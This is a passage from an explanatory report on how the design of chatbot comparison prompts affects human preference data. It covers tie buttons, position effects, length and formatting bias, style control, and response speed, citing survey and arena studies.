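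Later studies found the same tendency with other foods. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008), most people stated a preference between identical samples of crisps, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies. In 2014, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues called the effect "well-established" in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*.

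One likely cause is the question itself. If a researcher hands someone two cups and asks which they prefer, the person may assume that the cups contain different drinks. Kim and colleagues call such cues the hidden "demand characteristics" of a test. When they instead asked people to rate how much they liked each sample, false preferences were slightly less common. Another possible cause, which Sela and Simonson (2025) suggest in *The feeling of preference*, is that people feel they have a preference, or ought to be able to form one, before they see the options. But their experiments were about why people avoid a middle option, and did not use identical products.

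The number of "no preference" options also affects how often people choose one. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three versions, the share of people who chose one of them rose to as much as 60%. Showdown and Arena each have two buttons for people who don't want to pick a winner, so they may collect more ties than a site with a single tie button, even if users' opinions are the same.

People in different countries also choose "no preference" at different rates. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, gave grapefruit juice to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people. When the two samples were identical, 24% of the Americans and 9% of the Japanese chose "no preference". If a chatbot company's users in Japan choose "tie" less often than its American users, they don't necessarily see a bigger difference between its models.

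The taste tests don't contradict the survey experiments, because the same group of people can make both errors. Some users with a slight preference will click "tie" to save effort, while some who see no difference will pick a response because they were asked to choose. The number of ties is therefore a poor estimate of the number of indifferent users.

### Identical pairs in a chatbot

A chatbot company could run the same kind of test by occasionally generating one answer and showing it twice. The results would show what people click when neither answer is better. If only 30% click "tie", the company knows that most people don't report a tie even when the answers are identical.

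In food research, the share of people who state a preference between identical samples is called the "identicality norm". Christensen and colleagues explain that it varies by type of product and helps researchers interpret tests of real products. Suppose that when users compare two identical answers, 35% choose the left one, 35% choose the right one and 30% call a tie. When the company compares two different models, 45% choose each model and 10% call a tie. The win rate is 50%, as it would be if users were indifferent, but they call far fewer ties than they do for identical answers, so many of them must see a difference. There are probably two groups of users with opposite tastes, or two kinds of request that suit different models. In that case, the company might do better to keep both models than to pick one.

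The company would need a fairly large number of identical pairs. With 200 pairs, a measured tie rate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of more than six percentage points, and with 1,000 the margin is almost three. Christensen and colleagues found that one proposed test for comparing real pairs with the norm gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample. They recommend tests that allow for the uncertainty in both sets of results.

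Identical pairs are less useful for judging individual users. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) discusses using them to identify people who avoid "no preference" and removing those people from the analysis. If about 70% of people state a false preference, as in the crisp experiment, this would remove most of the sample, including people who take real comparisons seriously but felt obliged to pick something. The method doesn't work in a forced choice, because even someone who reads every word has to click one of the copies.

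The taste tests may also exaggerate how often chatbot users would state false preferences. Two crisps from the same bag are never exactly alike, and tasters have to compare the second with their memory of the first. A chatbot user can look back and forth between two texts and see that they match. Identical pairs can therefore help detect careless answers, because a user who picks a side despite having a tie button may not have compared the texts at all. But users could also easily notice the test. One user on OpenAI's forum has already complained about near-identical answers, and exact copies would look even more like a fault.

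To make the test less conspicuous, the company could have one model answer the same request twice. Users would then see two different texts, but neither side should win more often overall because the same model wrote both. However, one answer might be better, so a user who picks it isn't stating a false preference. This version can show whether the interface favours one side, but not how well the tie button works.

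Exact copies also waste users' time. If 1,000 people spend half a minute each on them, that is more than eight hours of reading, and none of those people gets a different second answer. The company can limit the harm by replacing some of its normal comparisons with identical pairs, so that nobody sees more prompts than before, and by showing each user at most one identical pair.

### An example with 1,000 prompts

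Suppose a company asks 1,000 users to compare an answer from a new model with one from an old model. Of these users, 300 read both answers and are indifferent, and 200 are in a hurry and read neither. The other 500 read both, and 300 prefer the new model's answer while 200 prefer the old model's, so the new model wins 60% of the time among users with a preference. The company places the answers in random order, so users who click arbitrarily split evenly between the models on average.

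In a forced choice, the 300 indifferent users give each model 150 votes, and the 200 hurried users give each model 100. The new model wins 550 to 450, a win rate of 55%, but half of the labels reflect no preference.

A tie button requires some assumptions about who will use it:

- Of the indifferent users, 30% call a tie, as in the crisp experiment. That makes 90 ties, and the other 210 users divide evenly.
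- Half of the hurried users click "tie" to get on with their work, which adds 100 ties. The other 100 divide evenly.
- One in ten of the users with a preference clicks "tie" because the preference is slight. This adds 50 ties and removes 30 votes for the new model and 20 for the old one.

Suppose there is an early skip but no tie button, and 90% of the hurried users skip. The indifferent users don't yet know they will be indifferent, so they skip at the same rate as users who will have a preference, say 20%. This removes 180 hurried users, 60 indifferent users and 100 users who would have had a preference.

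| Design | New model chosen | Old model chosen | Tie or skip | New model's share of choices | Choices that reflect a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 550 | 450 | 0 | 55.0% | 50% |
| Tie button | 425 | 335 | 240 | 55.9% | 59% |
| Early skip | 370 | 290 | 340 | 56.1% | 61% |

Both buttons make the labels somewhat cleaner, but they barely change the win rate. Most of the remaining arbitrary choices come from indifferent users. They often pick a side even when they could call a tie, and they can't use an early skip to report indifference. If the company had two tie buttons and 60% of indifferent users clicked one of them, the new model's share would still be only 56.7%.

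The result also depends on how the company counts ties. Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes three common methods: dividing them equally between the products, dividing them in proportion to the other votes, and leaving them out. The last two always give the same percentage, which is 55.9% here. Dividing the 240 ties equally, as Scale AI does, gives the new model 545 out of 1,000, or 54.5%.

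That is slightly lower than in the forced choice. An indifferent user who picks at random gives each model half a vote on average, while a tie gives each exactly half, so moving these users to the tie button makes the win rate less noisy without changing its expected value. The win rate drops because the company no longer counts the preferences of the 50 users with a slight preference. If a company counts ties as half a win and places the answers at random, it shouldn't expect a tie button to bring the win rate closer to 60%.

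The button is still useful if the company reports ties separately. "42.5% chose the new model, 33.5% the old one and 24% neither" is more informative than "54.5%", and a separate count for "both bad" would show how often both models failed. The button also helps the company avoid some training labels that would teach a reward model to score two responses differently when users saw no difference.

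The percentages in this example are guesses, except the one from the crisp experiment. A company could measure some of them by randomly giving users different sets of buttons for the same pair of models. If adding a tie button took the same number of votes from both models, the lost votes were probably mostly arbitrary. If it took more votes from the leading model, some users with a real preference were probably clicking it to avoid choosing.

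## Where to place the two answers, and how to measure position effects

In the example with 1,000 prompts, arbitrary clicks favoured neither model only because the company placed the answers in random order. A position effect occurs when an answer's placement alone changes how often people choose it. The change is usually a few percentage points in ordinary surveys, but in one coding tool it was far larger than any measured difference between the models.

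Position can matter because a satisficing user may stop at the first acceptable answer, and because one answer may be easier to select. For example, its button may be closer to the user's thumb, or its key may be easier to press.

### Order effects in surveys

Krosnick and Alwin's (1987) theory of order effects predicts that people will favour the first options in a list they can see, but the last options when an interviewer reads the list aloud. Hearing the second option interrupts people's thinking about the first, and the last option is freshest in their minds when they have to answer.

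*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) tested the prediction about spoken options with 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. Each question had two options, like a comparison prompt. About half the respondents heard them in one order, and the rest heard the reverse. On average, people chose an option 2.19 percentage points more often when they heard it last. The last option had a significant advantage in 19.2% of the experiments, and the first in 1.8%.

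The effect was larger when the question had longer words and sentences, and when the options were full sentences instead of single words. It averaged 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.57 points among those who had been to college. It also grew with the number of earlier questions, but not in surveys with 20 or fewer of them, and few chatbot users will see more than 20 comparisons in a row.

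Chatbot users normally read the answers on a screen, where the first option should have the advantage. In *Eye-Tracking Data*, Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008) recorded eye movements during a web survey and found that people looked longer at the first few options in a list than at the last few. Putting two options side by side may not remove the difference. In *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions* (Selivanova and Krabbe, 2018), ten people compared pairs of health descriptions and looked slightly longer at the one on the left, though ten people are too few to show how general this is.

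Position effects also depend on how fast people answer and how much they know. In one web survey of American adults, people with little education who finished fastest were the most likely to favour early options on some rating scales. In surveys about 40 issues before the US Supreme Court, order shifted answers by 2.8 points overall, but the predicted shift was 17.4 points for people who knew little about the issue and got a long question. Someone comparing two 500-word answers on an unfamiliar subject is in a similar situation.

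### Programmers and the Tab key

The most detailed data on position from people at work come from Copilot Arena, where programmers press Tab to accept the top suggestion and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. Arena (formerly LMArena) reported in an early analysis of about 10,000 votes that 82% of accepted suggestions were the top one, and Chi and colleagues later reported 86%. Since the tool places the models at random, these figures mean that a suggestion was 64–72 percentage points more likely to be accepted on top than at the bottom. The equivalent difference in the telephone surveys was about 2 points.

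Some of these programmers may have pressed Tab without reading anything. Arena doubted that this was the main cause, because the median time between seeing the suggestions and choosing one was 7 seconds. Chi and colleagues found a median of 6 seconds for people who chose the top suggestion and 9 seconds for those who chose the bottom one. Six seconds is too long for a reflex, but in that time a programmer could read a few lines of code, find them acceptable and press Tab without looking at the alternative.

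Another of their results fits that explanation. People who chose the bottom suggestion took longer to decide when the two suggestions were more alike, presumably because the differences were harder to find. People who chose the top one showed no such trend, perhaps because many of them weren't comparing the suggestions at all.

Indifference probably explains some of the top choices too. The tool shows only one suggestion when both models write the same code, but two suggestions may still differ only in the name of a variable.

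The 82% also covers only the suggestions that programmers accepted, which were a small fraction of those they saw. Votes from people who settle for the top answer are likely to be overrepresented, because people who read both answers carefully and like neither don't vote.

### Paid annotators

Professional annotators show much smaller position effects. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators hired through Scale AI first rated each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose the better one and wrote down why. They couldn't call the answers equally good, a restriction meant to make them look harder for differences. The second answer won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first won 36.5%. In the rest, the annotators' preferences roughly cancelled out. Most of the 5.1-point gap came from comparisons where one answer was only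 "slightly better".

Even this small gap may not be a position effect. Wang and colleagues say that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. In the separate helpfulness ratings, the second answer also scored higher more often, in 39.3% of cases compared with 33.9% for the first. This would be expected if the second answers were better, but the order could also have influenced how annotators rated them.

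In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) tested for position effects more directly. Their annotators compared answers in ten Indian languages on a smartphone, and 10% of the pairs appeared a second time with the answers swapped. On average, the verdict stayed the same for over 90% of these pairs. Each verdict combined three people's votes, which would hide some individual inconsistency, but the annotators also chose the two positions about equally often overall.

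These annotators worked under very different conditions from a programmer with a deadline. They earned 10 rupees per item, spent about five minutes on each, and had to record a spoken reason for their choice. They could also declare a tie.

### Keys, layout and pay

Copilot Arena differs from these annotation projects in so many ways that the data can't show which difference matters most. An obvious candidate is the Tab key, which programmers already use to accept suggestions in other tools, and Copilot Arena was designed to feel familiar. The layout also gives people a natural place to start reading, and they may find the code they need there, whereas annotators have no use for either answer and are paid to compare them.

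Chatbot users are somewhere in between. Like the programmer, they want to get on with a task and aren't paid to judge. But a chatbot's two buttons are usually about equally easy to click, and its answers may take longer to read than a few lines of code. The position effect in a chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from a few points to several dozen, so a company can't rely on a figure from another product.

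The interface can at least avoid the most obvious causes of position effects. Selecting either answer should take the same number of clicks or use equally convenient keys, and neither should be selected in advance. Both should also be visible from the start, with neither behind a tab or a swipe, because Galesic and colleagues found that people were reluctant to pay attention to initially hidden options.

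On a wide screen, two columns let the developer compare the fixes line by line. On a phone, or in the narrow panes that David Young complained about on OpenAI's forum, columns make each answer hard to read. Stacking the answers keeps them legible but puts the second one below the first, perhaps by several screens. If the buttons come after both answers, the second one will also be closer to them, so it is hard to predict which answer will benefit. A company could randomly assign each user one of the two layouts and measure which produces the smaller position effect.

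### How many votes are default picks?

Arena reported that programmers accepted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 86.7% of votes when its answer was on top and 23.4% when it was at the bottom. For Google's Gemini Flash, the figures were 85% and 12.8%.

A simple model turns these numbers into an estimate of default picks. Suppose that a share $q$ of votes always go to the top suggestion. In the remaining votes, programmers judge both suggestions and choose the model in question with probability $w$, wherever it appears. Then

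$$P(\text{chosen on top}) = q + (1-q)\,w$$

$$P(\text{chosen at the bottom}) = (1-q)\,w$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $q$. For Sonnet, $q$ is 86.7% − 23.4%, or about 63%. The other 37% of votes come from people who judge, and Sonnet's 23.4% at the bottom must all come from them. Its win rate among people who judge is therefore 23.4 / 36.7, or 64%. For Gemini Flash, $q$ is 72% and the win rate is 12.8 / 27.8, or 46%.

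If Arena averaged the two positions, Sonnet would have a win rate of 55% and Gemini Flash 49%. Under this model, an 18-point difference among the people who judge becomes a 6-point difference in the votes.

However, the two values of $q$ should be the same. Programmers don't see the models' names until they have voted, so someone who always takes the top suggestion can't do so more often for Gemini Flash. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the votes were spread evenly over the nine models then in the tool, each model had roughly 1,100 votes in each position, and the 9-point difference between the two values would be about four times its standard error.

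The mistake is probably assuming that a fixed share of picks are defaults. Whether a programmer looks at the second suggestion may depend on the first. Sonnet and Gemini Flash did almost equally well on top, where a suggestion may only need to look acceptable. Sonnet did nearly twice as well as Gemini Flash at the bottom, where a suggestion is picked only if the programmer passes over the top one. Sonnet may have been better at the cases where other models visibly failed. Arena had not found the reason when it published the figures, so 64% and 46% are best treated as rough estimates.

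### What random placement repairs

Holbrook and colleagues advise survey organisations to rotate the order of their options routinely. The answers in comparison prompts need to be rotated too. If 63% of votes were default picks for the top answer, a model that always appeared there would beat an equally good one in 82% of votes. Even with a position effect of only 5 points, it would win 52.5% of votes, half as far above 50% as a new model with a true win rate of 55%. With random placement, each model benefits from the position effect about equally often, so neither has an advantage on average.

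The company should randomise the order of the answers separately for each comparison. If it assigned each user a fixed order, a user who always clicked the first answer would vote for the same model every time. It should also check that each model appeared on top about equally often. In 1,000 random placements, one model could easily end up on top 530 times, and with 63% default picks those 30 extra placements would raise its win rate by about 2 points. Watts and colleagues avoided this imbalance by making each model appear equally often in each position. The company could also calculate the win rate separately for each position and average the two.

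Random placement doesn't restore the information that default picks destroy. They pull every win rate towards 50%:

$$\text{measured win rate} = 50\% + (1-q)(w - 50\%)$$

Sonnet is 14 points above an even split among people who judge, but only 5 points above it in the votes as a whole. Default picks may have narrowed the gaps in the full ranking too. The strengths that Chi and colleagues estimated range from 0.07 for the best of ten models to −0.15 for the worst, so the best would beat the worst in only 55% of votes. The top suggestion got 86% of votes. If 72% of all votes were default picks for it, the best model would win about 70% of the time among people who judged. A company that saw only the 55% might conclude that a cheaper model was almost as good.

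Random placement also leaves individual labels wrong. With 63% default picks, about 630 of every 1,000 votes go to the top answer regardless of its quality. The answer those users would have preferred is at the bottom about half the time, so roughly 315 labels are wrong. These errors largely cancel out in a win rate, but each one trains the reward model to score the worse answer higher.

### Adding a position term

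A company can estimate the position effect and the strength of its models at the same time by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula. If model A is on top and model B at the bottom, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A + \alpha}}{e^{s_A + \alpha} + e^{s_B}}$$

The term $\alpha$ works like extra strength for whichever model is on top. If it is zero, position has no effect, and if it is negative, the bottom position has the advantage. To estimate $\alpha$, the company runs a logistic regression that predicts whether the top answer wins. Each model has a variable that is 1 when that model is on top, −1 when it is at the bottom and 0 when it isn't in the pair. The intercept is $\alpha$.

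Chi and colleagues used this regression without the intercept $\alpha$ and relied on random placement to keep the ranking fair. But when the answer on top wins 86% of the time between two equally strong models, $\alpha$ is about 1.8, while the published strengths of the best and worst models differ by only 0.22. Leaving out such a large term shrinks the estimated differences between models, though it doesn't favour any of them.

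Arena's figures for Sonnet illustrate the correction if we treat all of Sonnet's opponents as one average model. Sonnet's odds of winning were 0.867 / 0.133 when its answer was on top and 0.234 / 0.766 when it was at the bottom. The logarithms of these odds are 1.87 and −1.19. Their average, 0.34, is Sonnet's advantage without the position effect, and it corresponds to a win rate of 59%. Half the difference between the logarithms, 1.53, is $\alpha$. The same calculation for Gemini Flash gives a win rate of 48% and an $\alpha$ of 1.83.

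| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted when on top | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Accepted when at the bottom | 23.4% | 12.8% |
| Win rate, average of both positions | 55% | 49% |
| Win rate with a position term | 59% | 48% |
| Win rate if a fixed share always picks the top | 64% | 46% |

All three methods put Sonnet ahead, but by different amounts. The position term assumes that everyone leans towards the top answer and that a strong enough preference can overcome this. The calculation with $q$ assumes that some people ignore quality and the rest ignore position. Real users probably include both kinds. The two values of $\alpha$ also differ, so one position term for all votes is too simple here as well.

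The company can add separate terms for phones and computers, for long and short answers, or for users who have voted many times. Copilot Arena records each user's anonymous ID and each model's position, so its data could show whether a few programmers nearly always press Tab or most of them favour it slightly.

### Swapping the answers

A swap test measures position effects by showing the same two answers in both orders, as *PARIKSHA* did with its repeated pairs. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used one to study AI models that judge other models' answers. It counted a judgment as biased towards the first position if the judge chose the answer shown first both times. A judge choosing at random would do this a quarter of the time, so only a higher share suggests a preference for the first position.

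The swap test suits annotators better than chatbot users. A developer who has just chosen between two fixes will not want to compare them again and will probably remember the first choice. The company could give the swapped pair to paid annotators, but this would measure the annotators' position effect, not the developer's.

With random placement, the company can measure the position effect without repeating any comparisons. Each model appears on the left about half the time, so without a position effect, the left answer should get about half of the votes that pick a winner. If it gets 58%, an answer's chance of winning is 16 points higher on the left than on the right, with a margin of error of about 2 points for 10,000 votes. The same calculation works for pairs in which one model has answered twice, but those pairs use up extra prompts.

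The company has to record where each answer originally appeared. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined more than 27,000 human choices from three existing datasets and randomly relabelled the answers in each pair as A or B. The human choices then split almost evenly between A and B. The relabelling guaranteed this whatever the people had originally seen, so the even split doesn't show that people are unaffected by position. Three AI models that judged the pairs in the new order chose B 52%, 53% and 61% of the time, so replacing users with AI judges would not necessarily remove position effects.

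The original positions can also show an even split when users haven't judged the answers carefully. If phone users tend to pick the bottom answer and computer users the top one, the two habits can cancel out in the total. The company should therefore check each layout and device separately as well. Even a detailed analysis of position will not identify users who click at random, because they favour neither position.

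## Long answers, slow answers and skimming

Users who skim are also hard to identify from position alone, because they may look at both answers and make a real choice, though one based on what they can see at a glance.

Adults typically read English silently at about 240 words a minute. At that speed, the developer with the crashing shop needs just over four minutes to read two 500-word answers once, without testing any code or rereading to compare details. Few people will spend that long on a question they didn't ask for. In ten seconds, the developer could read about 40 words, or 4% of the text.

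### What people look at

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to estimate where paid workers looked while comparing two chatbot answers side by side. On average, people gave the most attention to the early part of each answer. With longer answers, they spent more of their time near the beginning and moved on more slowly. Some people read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all.

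These workers had more reason to read than most chatbot users do. They had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and summarise it afterwards. The researchers also removed 24 of the original 83 workers after checking how much text each worker had looked at and how good their summaries were.

The further people read into an answer, the more likely they were to choose it. Chang and colleagues think this is because people tend to finish answers they like. How far people read could also affect their choice, since someone who reads only one answer properly will probably choose that one.

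*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used a dedicated eye tracker in a laboratory to record how 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, read and compared answers averaging 58 words. Their eyes never settled on about half of the words. Practised readers take in many short or predictable words without looking straight at them, so the participants didn't necessarily miss half the content. But a 58-word answer takes only about 15 seconds to read, and people are unlikely to be more thorough with 500 words.

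### What a skimmer can judge

A skimmer can see how long an answer is, whether it has headings and lists, how it begins and how confident it sounds. Skimming is enough for the developer to reject an answer in the wrong programming language. But at a glance, the lock that stops working once the shop runs on several servers looks as good as the database transaction. The developer could also overlook a wrong command in the ninth paragraph. A missing warning is even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen shows that it was left out.

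Votes from LMArena's website suggest that people often don't react to smaller errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues analysed about 5,000 of these votes in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024). They had an AI model, GPT-4-Turbo, look for errors in the answers and rate other qualities, then estimated how often an answer would win if it were better in only one respect. An answer with fewer severe errors had a 63% chance of winning. The chance was 52% for fewer moderate errors and 49% for fewer minor ones, so neither made much difference. In casual conversations, voters favoured length more than any other quality.

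Skimming is only one explanation for this. Many voters presumably didn't know enough to recognise the errors, however carefully they read. GPT-4-Turbo also made mistakes; the researchers agreed with only about 85% of its error ratings.

Citations are another feature that people can see without reading closely, though checking them means opening the sources. *Search Arena* (2025), which analyses votes on chatbots that search the web, found that people preferred answers with more citations. Citations that were irrelevant to the claim helped almost as much as citations that supported it.

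Voters in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) were more discerning. When judging answers to research questions, they preferred fewer but more varied citations. They also tended to reject answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, which they couldn't have noticed just by counting citations. Longer answers still had a clear advantage.

### Length and formatting in SEAL Showdown

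Scale AI found that length had a large effect on people's choices in SEAL Showdown, where they compare answers during their own conversations. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than the other won 67% of the time and lost 20%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the time.

Reading an extra 1,500 words takes more than six minutes. Most users probably didn't do this in the middle of a conversation, so many must have judged the longer answer by its appearance or by the parts they needed. However, a gap of 2,000 tokens is extreme, and in some of these pairs the shorter answer may have been obviously incomplete.

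Showdown's users also preferred answers with more formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which formatted their answers inconsistently, tended to rank lower. Formatting can impress people who don't read the text, but it can also help a hurried reader find the right paragraph, so a preference for it isn't necessarily superficial.

### Style control

Style control is a statistical method for separating the effects of length and formatting from the strength of a model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, from the research group that started what is now LMArena, describes how it works. The method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula, in much the same way as the position term:

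$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A + \gamma z}}{e^{s_A + \gamma z} + e^{s_B}}$$

Here $z$ measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and $\gamma$ is the size of the length effect. To calculate $z$, LMSYS starts with

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

This is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescales the result so that a $z$ of 1 is a typical difference in length (one standard deviation). A logistic regression estimates $\gamma$ together with the strengths of all the models.

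LMSYS added similar terms for lists, headings and bold text. It estimated a $\gamma$ of 0.249 for length, which means that an answer with a typical length advantage has a 56% chance of beating one from an equally strong model. The coefficients for formatting were much smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

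The correction dropped OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In Showdown, controlling for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th.

But style control can't show why longer answers win. Suppose 1,000 users compare answers from two equally strong models, and the longer answer wins 560 times. Perhaps 120 users skimmed and picked the longer answer, while the other 880 read both and split evenly. Or perhaps everyone read both, and 560 people preferred the longer answer because it explained more. The votes are the same in both cases, so $\gamma$ is too. The company should remove the length effect in the first case, but doing so in the second would penalise models for something users value.

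LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. If one model regularly added useful warnings, such as telling the developer that a lock won't work on several servers, the regression could attribute part of their value to length.

*SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. The longer answer has a 54% chance of winning there (a length coefficient of 0.141), compared with 56% on LMArena's main site (0.25) and 58% on Search Arena (0.33). *SciArena* interprets its low coefficient as a sign of more reliable data. The difference could mean that expert readers rely less on length as a shortcut, but the questions and answers also differ between the sites.

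An experiment would be more convincing. A company could have one model write a short and a long version of the same answer, with the same facts and warnings in both. If hurried users preferred the long version and users with plenty of time preferred the short one, the hurried users would probably be treating length as a sign of quality.

### When shorter answers win

In Copilot Arena's code-editing mode, programmers highlight some code, describe the change they want and choose between two edited versions. After about 3,000 votes, Arena found that people tended to prefer shorter responses. The evidence is weak because it comes from only six models, and Arena notes that those with shorter responses may simply have been better.

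The result is plausible, though. Extra text can make an explanation seem more helpful, but each extra line in an edit is one more for the programmer to check and maintain. A careful programmer might prefer the smaller change for that reason, and a careless one might prefer it because it takes less time to approve. A company shouldn't assume that low effort always favours long answers, or apply a chatbot's length correction to a coding tool.

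### Slow answers

Showdown's users were also more likely to choose answers that took longer to load, even when the regression controlled for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people may unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign that the model is thinking more deeply, but acknowledges that the cause could be something it didn't measure.

An experiment supports the idea that a delay can make an answer seem better. In the experiment, reported in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people received answers from a single model after different delays. According to the summary in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than the 9- and 20-second groups did, and as less useful than the 9-second group did. Very long waits could have the opposite effect, according to the experiment's own report,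 because people may start to see them as inefficiency.

*Worth the Wait?* cites evidence that people trust an algorithm's predictions less when they arrive slowly, but the report on the experiment cites evidence that people can trust slow advice more. These studies concern ratings of individual answers. Users might react differently when two answers load at once, because one can finish while the other is still appearing.

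### Voting before the second answer is ready

The coding tool Windsurf lets users vote for a fast answer without waiting for the slower one. Its Arena Mode, which Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) introduced in January, runs two AI agents on the same request. According to Windsurf's user guide, *Arena Mode*, each agent works in a separate copy of the code. Users can continue both conversations independently before clicking a button to choose the better one. If they let Windsurf choose the models at random, it hides the models' names until they vote.

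Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* covers 40,000 votes collected in a week. Several small, fast models beat larger ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro, for example, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro even ranked higher on its "low" thinking setting than on "high". Cognition concluded that "the people want speed", although it said that the highest-ranked models combined speed with quality.

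Cognition has a commercial interest in this conclusion because its model SWE-1.5, which beat Claude Haiku in the ranking, is known mainly for its speed. Cognition acknowledged how this looked and said it had used Arena's published ranking method. But that doesn't make the result neutral, because Cognition also chose the voting rule, which rewards speed. It hadn't published separate results for different kinds of tasks or users, so outsiders couldn't check where the fast models did well.

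The votes could reflect satisficing. Suppose 1,000 developers each give a bug to a fast model and a slow one. 600 of them think the fast model's fix looks good enough and vote for it before seeing the slow model's. The other 400 wait, and 350 of them choose the slow model, so the fast model wins 65% of the votes. Yet if all 1,000 had waited and read both fixes, 700 might have preferred the slow model's.

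People who voted before the slower answer finished could also have had a good reason not to wait. A developer with a broken online shop may prefer an adequate fix now to an excellent one in ten minutes. Cognition argues that a programmer can get further with three quick exchanges than with one long request to a slower model. If so, speed is part of what makes a model useful, and an early vote is a sensible judgment about which model to work with, though it is still weak evidence of which one writes better code.

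Copilot Arena prevents early votes by waiting for the slower suggestion and showing both at once. Cognition calls this kind of delay a "speed penalty" because fast models get no credit for being fast.

A company that allows early votes should at least record whether the second answer had finished. But discarding the early votes would bias the results against the fast model, because the developers who wait are disproportionately those whose first answer was poor. In the example above, the fast model's win rate would drop from 65% to 12.5%.

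A better approach would be to hold back the faster answer for a random half of users. Their votes would show which answers people prefer when both arrive together, and the difference between the two groups would show how much arriving first helps. The company could also check how often early voters later replaced the code they accepted, to find out whether they had chosen well.

### Do LMArena's voters skim?

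Surge AI, a company that sells human annotations, claims that LMArena's voters spend two seconds skimming before they click. It also says models can climb the ranking with longer answers, bold headings and emojis. Surge AI benefits if AI companies lose confidence in free votes from the public, and it gives no timing data for the two-second figure.

Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. A reviewer who always picked a side would disagree with about half of votes cast by coin flip, so the figure, taken literally, implies that the votes contained no useful information. But Surge AI doesn't explain how it selected the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. Li and colleagues also found that severe errors make an answer less likely to win, which suggests that voters notice some differences in quality.

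A vote for a wrong answer doesn't prove that the voter skimmed. In one of Surge AI's examples, the winning answer said that a nine-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which has almost twice the area. A voter could have read this carefully and believed it.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* addresses a different critique and defends the site's approach as "grounded in real-world uses". To correct for length and formatting, LMArena uses style control. Surge AI dismisses such corrections as an attempt to get rigorous results from bad data. It has a point, since style control can remove the average advantage of long answers but can't recover the judgment a skimmer would have made after reading both. That doesn't make the ranking worthless, because it still includes the votes of people who did read the answers.

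### Making the differences easier to see

The simplest remedy is to ask users to compare shorter answers, since two 100-word answers take less than a minute to read. If the company prompts users only when both answers happen to be short, however, it learns nothing about its models' long answers. It could instead tell both models to be brief, but then it would be testing them in a style they may not normally use.

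For long answers, the interface could highlight the differences. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims. It shows less relevant claims in lighter text and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Users can still read the original text, and they can open or close the list of claims.

Shi and colleagues tested the tool with 160 paid participants, who each made five comparisons with it and five with a plain side-by-side display. The answers in each pair were similar in length, so participants couldn't simply choose the longer one. Participants agreed with the preference labels in an existing dataset 66.3% of the time with the tool and 61.6% with the plain display, but took 18 seconds longer on average with the tool. The improvement rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out people who were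 completely certain of their choice.

This gain is modest, and it is a gain in agreement with earlier annotators, who may have been wrong. Some participants also found the extra information distracting in simple comparisons. Eighteen seconds is reasonable when a company is paying for careful labels, but a developer in a hurry might well refuse to take that long. The tool also isn't suited to judging tone or style, which people can only assess by reading the whole text.

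For code, a chatbot could do something simpler and highlight the lines that differ, as programmers' tools already do for two versions of a file. If the developer's two fixes share 40 lines and differ in six, highlighting those six would save a lot of reading. With prose, an AI model would have to pick out the differences that matter, and if it didn't flag the missing warning about several servers, the user would probably overlook it.

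Readable panes would also help, especially if each one shows the whole answer without its own scrollbar. This would remove one reason to give up on a long answer, though people might still not read 1,000 words.

Finally, the company could ask only when the answers differ early. Since people pay the most attention to the beginning, a comparison is more informative if the first few lines recommend different fixes. Software could compare the openings and skip pairs that start the same way. But these prompts would favour models that write good openings, and would rarely reveal that a model tends to go wrong near the end. The company could send a random sample of the skipped pairs to paid annotators, who have time to read to the end.

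## Checking whether a user read the answers

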